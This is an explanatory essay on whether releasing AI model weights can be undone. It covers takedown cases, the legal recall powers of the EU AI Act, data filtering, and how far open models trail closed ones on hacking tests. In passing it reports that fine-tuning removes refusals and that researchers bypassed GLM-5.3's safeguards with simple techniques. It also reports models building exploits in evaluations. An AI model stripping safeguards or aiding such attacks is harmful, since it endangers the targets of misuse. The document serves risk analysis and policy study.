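# Releasing or Withholding AI Model Weights: Which Choice Can Be Undone?

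## What releasing weights means and what the asymmetry claim says

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. A company that trains a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model remotely, or it can release the weights for anyone to download. If it keeps them private, it can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are released. The asymmetry claim, which many people accept, is that this difference makes keeping the weights private the safer choice as long as nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

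### One model from training to download

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a model called gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion weights. These are adjustable numbers in one large calculation, which takes in text cut into short pieces and gives a probability for each piece that might come next. The weights are useless at the start of training, so OpenAI fed the model trillions of pieces of text, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and kept adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. It had first filtered harmful material out of the text, especially hazardous biological knowledge. The training run took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which would be about 240 years on a single chip.

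A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, meaning any further training of an existing model, changes that. OpenAI trained the model to reason in steps and use tools such as a web browser by giving it problems in coding, mathematics and science. It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards whatever produced good answers. It also trained the model to refuse some requests, such as those for illicit advice. The reasoning and the refusals are both stored in the same 116.8 billion weights, not in a separate part added to the model.

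OpenAI stored most of those numbers in a compressed format, at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits in a 60.8-gibibyte file and runs on one large graphics processor. It published the file under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, alter and share it. The model took some 240 chip-years to produce, and anyone can now copy it about as easily as a folder of films.

This makes gpt-oss-120b an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the more familiar term "open source" implies more than most such releases provide, because developers often hold back the training data and full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for risk because they are enough to run a model and repurpose it.

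Repurposing usually means fine-tuning, a small amount of post-training on data that the new holder picks. A developer can fine-tune a model to write medical notes or to handle a language that its makers neglected. The same procedure removes refusals, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned private copies for biological and chemical misuse and for hacking. Its internal safety group concluded that even these copies stayed below the danger level the company labels "High".

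With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights, so the developer can put safeguards around the model as well as inside it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) lists several, including customer checks, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts for suspicious patterns. Some companies also sell fine-tuning this way, on their own machines and terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that under any such arrangement the developer can update the filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user or shut the whole system down. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy, which runs without the filters on the developer's servers, and anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals.

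There are many levels of access between total secrecy and total openness. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment, lists seven levels of access. For the asymmetry claim, the important distinction is between letting people fine-tune a model on the developer's servers and letting them download it.

### The claim, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

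1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. A developer can undo withholding, by publishing the weights later.
3. When the harm is uncertain, prefer the choice that someone can still undo.

Therefore, withhold for now.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, so evidence can count for or against them. Premise 3 is a rule for choosing. It rests on what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The rule makes sense if the developer can learn something by waiting, for example by running more tests, or if waiting gives other people time to prepare. It doesn't specify how much benefit a developer should give up to keep the choice open.

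Someone who accepts all three premises has a reason to withhold weights "for now" and to reconsider later. A permanent ban on publishing weights would need a different argument, because a ban that nobody reviews gives up flexibility, which is valuable according to premise 3.

### Copies, abilities and harm

The claim that a release can't be undone could be about the copies in circulation, the public's access to what the model can do, or the harm that somebody does with it. Each of these can be permanent when the others are not.

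Suppose an open-weight model can find a serious flaw in a widely used mail program, and the program's maintainers repair the flaw before anyone attacks. Every copy of the model still exists, but attackers can no longer use the flaw, and nobody has lost anything.

An ability can also become public while the weights of the model that first had it stay private. OpenAI never published the weights of o1, a model it built for step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model R1, which performed comparably to o1 on several standard tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If OpenAI deleted o1, the public would still have roughly what o1 could do, whether or not anyone ever used R1 to cause harm.

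Someone can use a model to cause lasting harm even if its weights aren't public and they soon lose access to it. For example, they might trick a hosted image generator into making a fake sexual picture of a real person, and post it. The provider can close the account and fix the filter the same afternoon, but the picture keeps circulating.

Premise 1 is easiest to defend as a claim about copies, but premise 3 calls for caution because of harm. To conclude that permanent copies pose a permanent danger, the argument needs the further premise that the release gives people a harmful ability they would not otherwise have, either now or later.

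### Marginal risk

That added danger is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that correctly answers alarming questions may still have a low marginal risk if the same answers are available in a library.

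How much a model adds to the risk varies a great deal by kind of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* cites early work on chatbots from 2023, in which people with an AI model and internet access found information relevant to biological weapons at about the same rate as people with internet access alone. It contrasts this with several studies of image generators, where the open release of models such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant rise in sexual images of real people made without their consent and in child sexual abuse material.

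OpenAI made this kind of comparison for gpt-oss-120b. On most of its biology tests, one or more existing open models came close to a copy of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That leaves room for some advance, and Zhang, who reviews OpenAI's research on the model, reports that OpenAI found the release could add some new biological capability. On a test of practical laboratory know-how, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model.

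If each developer measures its model against the last one released, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and proposes deciding on a tolerable level of risk first, then measuring releases against that fixed level.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

None of the writers discussed here disputes premise 1. They disagree about what to do with it.

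Kapoor and colleagues state without qualification that "open release of model weights is irreversible." When developers discover misuse, they can at least in theory restrict or block access to a closed model, but not to an open one. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the benefits of open models, including wider scientific study and less concentrated markets, to the same loss of central control that creates the risks. They find too little research to determine how large the marginal risk is for most kinds of misuse, and they call for more research rather than for withholding weights.

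The *International AI Safety Report* also says that a release with potential for misuse is "generally not reversible even when its risks are discovered later". It gives the example of Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose 405 billion weights fit on a USB stick. The report is less definite about what to do, advising governments to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and warning that different countries will reach different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes somewhat further, recommending that developers not publish weights without first evaluating the risks, and that the tests account for what malicious users could bring out by fine-tuning.

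*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, makes nearly the whole argument. It says that published weights remain permanently accessible, including to terrorists, so the costs and benefits of each release must be weighed rigorously. It calls publication "irresponsible" for models able to create weapons of mass destruction. It argues that keeping such models out of hostile hands is not a permanent defence but gives governments time to make society harder to attack. The paper does not apply this verdict to every model, and it grants that releases bring clear benefits and can help safety research.

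On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument to justify a delay on the scale of weeks. He postponed the company's planned open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, to allow more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Altman still intended to release the model and treated irreversibility as a reason to finish testing first. His post made no general case for withholding weights.

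One can accept premise 1 and still favour release. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal and describes himself as a firm supporter of open weights, concedes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that the strongest argument for restricting a release is that it is "effectively irreversible". He would still let developers publish by default. In his view, a government should block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This amounts to rejecting premise 3, because he would allow release when the evidence is unclear, while the asymmetry claim implies withholding. Özcan and colleagues also note that open-weight models come with "no undo button", but they put the burden of proof on developers, with access widening only as developers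 demonstrate safety.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei's position needs to be quoted exactly, because critics have accused Anthropic, the company he runs and the maker of the Claude models, of wanting open-weight models banned. He stated it after the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the US government was considering action against such models, and Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from an industry letter defending them.

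In his reply, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei writes that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". He also writes that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

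Amodei thus holds premise 1 but opposes a ban. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, a danger that he thinks doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes weights. His second is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights do affect that risk, but he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would achieve nothing, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the answers of another), and mandatory testing: "All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing."

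Amodei writes that whether open models pose an increased risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The asymmetry claim, by contrast, is about what a developer should do while the answer is still unknown. The two positions may lead to much the same result for a dangerous model, since a compulsory test before release presumably keeps some models private. For a model that passes, Amodei's position gives no reason to delay release.

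### The replies a reader will meet

Opponents of the asymmetry claim mostly do not dispute that copies are permanent. Some reply that the risk fades as other models catch up and defences improve, so a file that lasts for ever may add danger only for a while. Others turn to premise 2 and argue that restraint also causes permanent losses. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey (2026) grants that nobody can recall copied weights but notes that controlled access can also bring one-time losses, for instance if intruders compromise the provider or political actors capture it. The baseline version of the model applies a penalty for irreversibility to open release but not to controlled access, largely in line with the asymmetry claim, and Commey then varies that assumption.

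Another reply is that withheld weights may get out anyway. Thieves may steal them or insiders may leak them, and a rival may reach the same ability through distillation or independent work.

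## Checking whether released weights can be recalled

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to explain why open-weight models spread irreversibly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face grew to more than three million a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

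Developers, sharing sites and governments may still be able to make copies harder to find, more expensive to run or legally risky to use. How useful these measures are depends on whom they affect.

### Powers over a hosted model

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the powers a developer has over a hosted model but loses over any downloaded copy. The table shows what a developer can still do in place of each.

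| Power | Over a hosted model | Over a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | See requests and investigate suspicious accounts | See nothing, unless the holder reports it |
| Limit | Cap use, filter answers, bar particular people | Set licence terms, and sue if someone identifiable breaks them |
| Update | Replace the model for everyone at once | Publish a better version and hope that holders install it |
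| Suspend | Switch the model off, and on again later | Take down the developer's own download page |
| Retire | End the service for good | End support, while copies keep running |

After release, a developer can still update a model by publishing a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the original because of its fault has no reason to install the correction. Even users who want the fix may struggle to apply it, because many of them run derivatives, which are versions that somebody fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed for cheaper machines, and then uploaded again. A fix to the original weights doesn't carry over to derivatives, and the developer often doesn't know they exist. Toh and Jain add that the developer's safety tests don't carry over either.

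On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The suspension was crude, affecting many people the order did not target, but it took effect everywhere and Anthropic could reverse it. If the weights had been public, the same order could have stopped only Anthropic's own service.

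### Four attempts to take a model down

Microsoft has twice deleted a model soon after publishing it. On 15 April 2024, its researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models with up to 141 billion weights, then removed it a few hours later because they had missed required toxicity testing. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded and reposted the model. The cloud company OctoAI, which had just begun offering it to customers, kept it online under another name and published its own toxicity results. In July 2026, one re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so the remaining copies may have done little harm, but Microsoft could no longer finish the test before the public had the model.

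The second case was VibeVoice, which generates up to 90 minutes of realistic speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025. On 4 September it deleted the code and the larger version, which has about 7 billion weights, according to a notice on PyPI (2025), a public library of software packages. A user had already posted a backup of the code there. Microsoft said that some people were using the tool in ways it had not intended, and that it would keep the code offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could not become confident of that while copies circulated, and the notice now on its project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), omits this condition. The page still links to a smaller version with 1.5 billion weights, although Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration. Hugging Face still carried a copy of the larger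 version in August 2026.

Runway, a New York company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, after it had been public for almost two years. Researchers at Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and its training data had included links to child sexual abuse material. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of research models that it no longer maintained. A mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026. The remaining copies are a serious concern because, as Casper and colleagues report, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools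 for making synthetic child abuse material.

By 3 November 2025, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, after the model invented a rape accusation against US senator Marsha Blackburn. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and had never meant it to answer consumers' factual questions, Fortune (2025) reported. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and the weights stayed downloadable. Blackburn replied in a letter on 21 November, published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its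 models down completely until it could control them. Google could shut down its own services, but it has no way to shut down copies on other people's computers.

People noticed these withdrawals, but a successful one might leave no trace. A developer who deletes an obscure model before anybody saves it may well have recalled it, but can't confirm this because a download counter doesn't show who kept the file. Somebody has usually saved a copy of a model that people want. When the official page for Stable Diffusion 2 disappeared, a volunteer on Hugging Face's help forum pointed users to four re-uploads.

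### Whom the remaining controls bind

Sharing sites have more practical power over copies than the original developer does, because most people look for models there, but they use that power unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model that its uploader marketed for cyberattacks. In July, it had been hosting more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed the safeguards.

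When a site bans a model, users may simply move the files elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that hundreds of its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the banned models and re-upload them to Hugging Face, some with software that did this in batches. A ban makes a model harder to find by chance, which will deter some casual users, but it doesn't remove copies on other sites or private disks.

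Licences often make recall harder. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also chose for gpt-oss and which grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and share. The people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 could therefore point to Microsoft's permission. VibeVoice was released under the similarly permissive MIT licence, and the owner of one mirror, Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, maintains that the licence still applies to the deleted weights. A developer can write a stricter licence that forbids harmful uses and ends if the user breaks it, but such terms have little effect on an anonymous criminal, even if they influence a company with lawyers and assets.

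A developer that has not given everyone permission to share its weights can send copyright notices to the sites that host them, as Meta did after its LLaMA model leaked. Sites may want more than a complaint before they act. In an earlier dispute over who had the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face marked the page as having disputed rights and waited for a formal legal request (*Legal issue(s)*). It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since an automated process sets the numbers rather than a human author.

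Cloud providers know who pays them and can refuse to run a model, but only if they know which model is running. In November 2026, an intruder replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the company Prime Intellect was serving, with a modified copy that was already publicly available. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the copy was as capable as the original but had lost nearly all its refusals, and it answered customers' requests for just over two days. Prime Intellect could remove the copy from its own machines and contact the affected customers, but it could do nothing about the public file. A company that only rents out machines knows even less about what its customers run on them.

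Export controls are legally binding, but a government needs someone to give the order to. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models at the right chokepoints, places in the supply chain where a few firms control what gets through. In June, Anthropic was a chokepoint for its own hosted models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. After that, no single company could switch the model off. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. The Biden administration's controls on model weights covered only closed models, and Just Security predicted that controls on open ones would be porous.

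Governments can put pressure on the businesses around a model instead. Lawfare wrote that in September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, along with trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. Liability would bind American cloud companies and sharing sites, and through them their customers. Trade restrictions could make it harder for Moonshot to build its next model. Neither measure would delete existing copies of Kimi K3, whether in Brazil or on a private server in Texas.

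Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), so Beijing has more power than Washington over what their developers publish next. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open weights. Webster, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness against control. A Chinese ban would force developers to withhold future models but would not recall copies already downloaded. In the United States, a licensing scheme might face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech, as Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

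### Hardware as a limit on use

A large model is easier to copy than to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one large graphics processor. If Kimi K3 were stored as compactly, at 4.25 bits per weight, it would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary consumer disk, so size does almost nothing to stop people copying the model. To run it at a useful speed, however, they would need to hold the weights in fast memory, which would take about 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself.

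This keeps most people from running Kimi K3 on their own machines, but they can rent servers. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per processor, three servers with eight processors each would cost $72 an hour. That is a lot for a teenager but very little for a criminal gang that expects to steal millions. Many users can also share one running copy, so each customer of a cloud service that offers Kimi K3 pays only a small part of the bill.

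Renting servers makes the user depend once more on a company that can check identities and close accounts, so hardware needs and cloud rules reinforce each other. Both limits weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the price in this example halved twice, the same servers would cost $18 an hour, and at some point an individual could buy the equipment instead of renting it. New processors with more memory also weaken these limits, because fewer of them are needed to hold the model. Better compression does the same, and anyone can apply it to a file they already have. Users can already run a model too large for their computer's memory from ordinary disks, though very slowly.

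Hedlin points out that size was never a barrier to running smaller models, some of which work on a personal device. A developer who relies on a model's size to contain it should therefore ask how many people could afford to run it in three years, as well as today.

### What a legal recall can mean

The European Union's 2024 AI Act appears to provide a way to recall released models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 20 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to think it breaks the law.

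The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning products built on models, and it defines each by its aim. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition is applied to open-weight models, a developer can carry out a withdrawal by deleting its download pages and asking sharing sites to remove re-uploads.

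Recall would be harder because nobody keeps a register of who has weights that anyone may download. A carmaker with a faulty brake can look up who owns each car and write to them, but a model's developer could only warn the companies it knows about and publish a notice for everyone else. A European business that has built a product on the model would then have good reason to stop using it, since national authorities can order it to take an unlawful product off the market. But someone who uses a copy privately at home is not a "deployer" under the Act, whose definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

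The Act doesn't specify how much a developer must achieve when the copies are beyond its reach. The most sensible reading is that a recall order requires the developer to take every reasonable step, so a developer can comply fully while thousands of copies keep running. The threat of such an order may do more good before a release, by giving companies a reason to test carefully.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

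Safeguards built into the weights are copied along with them, so durable safeguards could partly make up for the inability to recall released weights. Ordinary refusals are not durable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Casper and colleagues conclude that defenders can only hope to make removing safeguards sufficiently laborious.

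Filtering the training data is the more promising approach, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. The developer removes dangerous material before training, so anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to find that material and train the model on it. According to Casper and colleagues, several 2025 studies found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. In one of them, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also tried to retrain filtered models on the missing material, and found them far more resistant than models with earlier kinds of safeguard. Their filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. A significant gap remained, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

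OpenAI's own researchers, however, found that the biology filtering for gpt-oss had been ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter a lot, but they can't compare the studies precisely because developers often don't disclose how much text they removed. So far, removing whole areas of science or engineering seems to last better than removing a niche topic. Filtering out toxic text to make a model better behaved doesn't last well either. Removing a whole field also removes legitimate uses, since a model that knows no virology can't help a virologist. Computer security may be harder still, because defenders need most of the knowledge that attackers use.

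Tamper-resistant training takes a model that may already have the knowledge and tries to make it hard to change later. Related "unlearning" methods try to erase selected knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues think both deserve more investment, but they acknowledge critics who say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail under pressure. The evidence so far favours the critics. Qi and colleagues retested published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently durable safeguard fail. Developers should therefore distrust claims of tamper resistance that rest only on the inventors' own tests.

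### How far a withdrawal reaches

Nobody can recall a copy of the weights from a person who means to keep it, and judging by WizardLM-2, a few hours online are enough for such people to get one. When deciding whether to release a popular model, developers can therefore treat premise 1 of the asymmetry claim as practically certain where it concerns copies.

How far anyone can still restrict the use of released weights depends on who holds the copy. An established company will usually stop using a model if a regulator or its cloud provider tells it to. A casual user may give up when the official page is gone, or may lack the hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3, but neither obstacle affects someone who already has a small model on a laptop. A criminal group with money can find a mirror and rent or buy machines, which would perhaps take some days and cost some thousands of dollars. For a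 hostile government, the delay and expense would be negligible.

The controls that remain after release therefore work best on the people least likely to cause a catastrophe. Data filtering is the main exception because it affects everyone who has the weights equally. But the developer has to do it before training, and so far it has worked for some kinds of knowledge and failed for others. A developer worried about careless businesses or casual pranksters can expect to correct part of a mistake, but one worried about well-funded attackers should decide as though it won't be able to correct a mistake after release.

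## Estimating how long a release adds risk

Many supporters of release accept that copies last forever but expect the danger to fade. Companies keep training better models, and sooner or later somebody publishes one. An attacker can then use the newer model, so the old weights add little risk. If this is right, an irreversible release may have mostly temporary effects, and the developer has to estimate how long they last.

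### A formula for fading risk

Commey turns this reply into a formula. For any group of users, what a release still adds after time t is

q · exp(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the group's members would have found a substitute if the developer had kept the weights private. The factor exp(−λt) is the chance that a member would still have no substitute at time t. The formula counts only members who would still have no substitute, because anyone who would have had an equally good model by then gains nothing from the release.

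The rate, λ, is one divided by the average wait. If attackers would need 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, λ is 12 ÷ 5.5, or about 2.18 a year. After six months the release adds exp(−2.18 × 0.5), or 34%, of the risk it added on the first day. After twelve months it adds 11%. If the average wait is longer, the added risk falls considerably more slowly.

| Average wait for a substitute | λ per year | Still added after 6 months | Still added after 12 months |
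|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.00 | 22% | 5% |
| 5.5 months | 2.18 | 34% | 11% |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 42% | 18% |
| 10 months | 1.20 | 55% | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.50 | 78% | 61% |

Summed over all future time, the formula comes to q ÷ λ, so doubling the wait doubles the total. With a 5.5-month wait, the release adds as much risk in total as if the group had the model's full usefulness for 5.5 months and then lost it.

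Commey's λ combines every route to a substitute, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through middlemen and releases by other companies. A hostile intelligence agency can try all of these, so its λ may be high. Opportunists, who would misuse a free download but would never seek out stolen weights, have far fewer routes. Commey suggests that their λ may be close to zero, in which case a release keeps adding nearly all of q. That seems right only while no other company publishes a comparable model, because opportunists can download a rival's weights just as easily. Their λ therefore depends almost entirely on what other developers release.

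The formula also assumes that the rate is constant, which means someone who has searched for a year is no closer to a substitute than on the first day. But a substitute often reaches everyone at once, when a company publishes it. If people knew that a rival model would arrive after exactly 5.5 months, the release would add 100% of q until that day and nothing afterwards. The total would be the same, but the 34% at six months would be wrong. The percentages are best read as averages over many possible arrival dates.

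Whether one model can substitute for another also depends on the task. Commey points out that a model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. A developer may therefore need a different λ for each dangerous use.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Nobody can observe λ directly, so the usual evidence is the capability lag, the time that open-weight models take to match a closed one. For a company considering publishing one of the best closed models, this is roughly how long the public would otherwise wait for comparable weights. If a company's model is already behind the frontier, the relevant wait is the time until the next open-weight model of that level, which may be much shorter. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it appeared in June 2026, and Moonshot's stronger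 Kimi K3 was due for download within about six weeks.

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technical person with little security experience to ones suited to an expert with ten years of it. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

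AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence for two reasons. It has only a few such networks, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

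Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The worked example uses 5.5 months, the midpoint of the newer range. Open-weight models also cost less to use. One full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

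The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a different method and got a similar answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined many tests on one scale, using a statistical technique that estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, again a lag of four months. On overall ability it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two later versions of Claude on coding, but it scored well below Opus 4.6 on a programming test CAISI wrote itself. A developer can't have trained on a test that outsiders keep private, so such tests are a useful check on published scores.

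In July the two institutes examined Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the frontier but above GLM-5.2, and did not give the lag in months. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws into working attacks, it never ran code of its choice on the target. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

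An average can understate the risk, though, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated failures would do an attacker more harm on a real network.

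### GLM-5.3 and the newest measurements

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Both came after the closed models in AISI's comparison, and AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat these jumps. GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of the jump. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, after extra safety testing.

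Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 built working exploits (code that successfully attacks a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic's researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They conclude that the model's release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

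Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results carry more weight. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October, with one attempt per flaw. The model averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). It reached the highest level on eight of the 41 flaws, and on seven of those it could run code of its choice. GLM-5.2 never reached the highest level. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679.

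In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, below GLM-5.2, and never submitted its work to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose almost fourteenfold. Attackers can change settings too, so a low score from outside testers is poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe. AISI likewise says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly.

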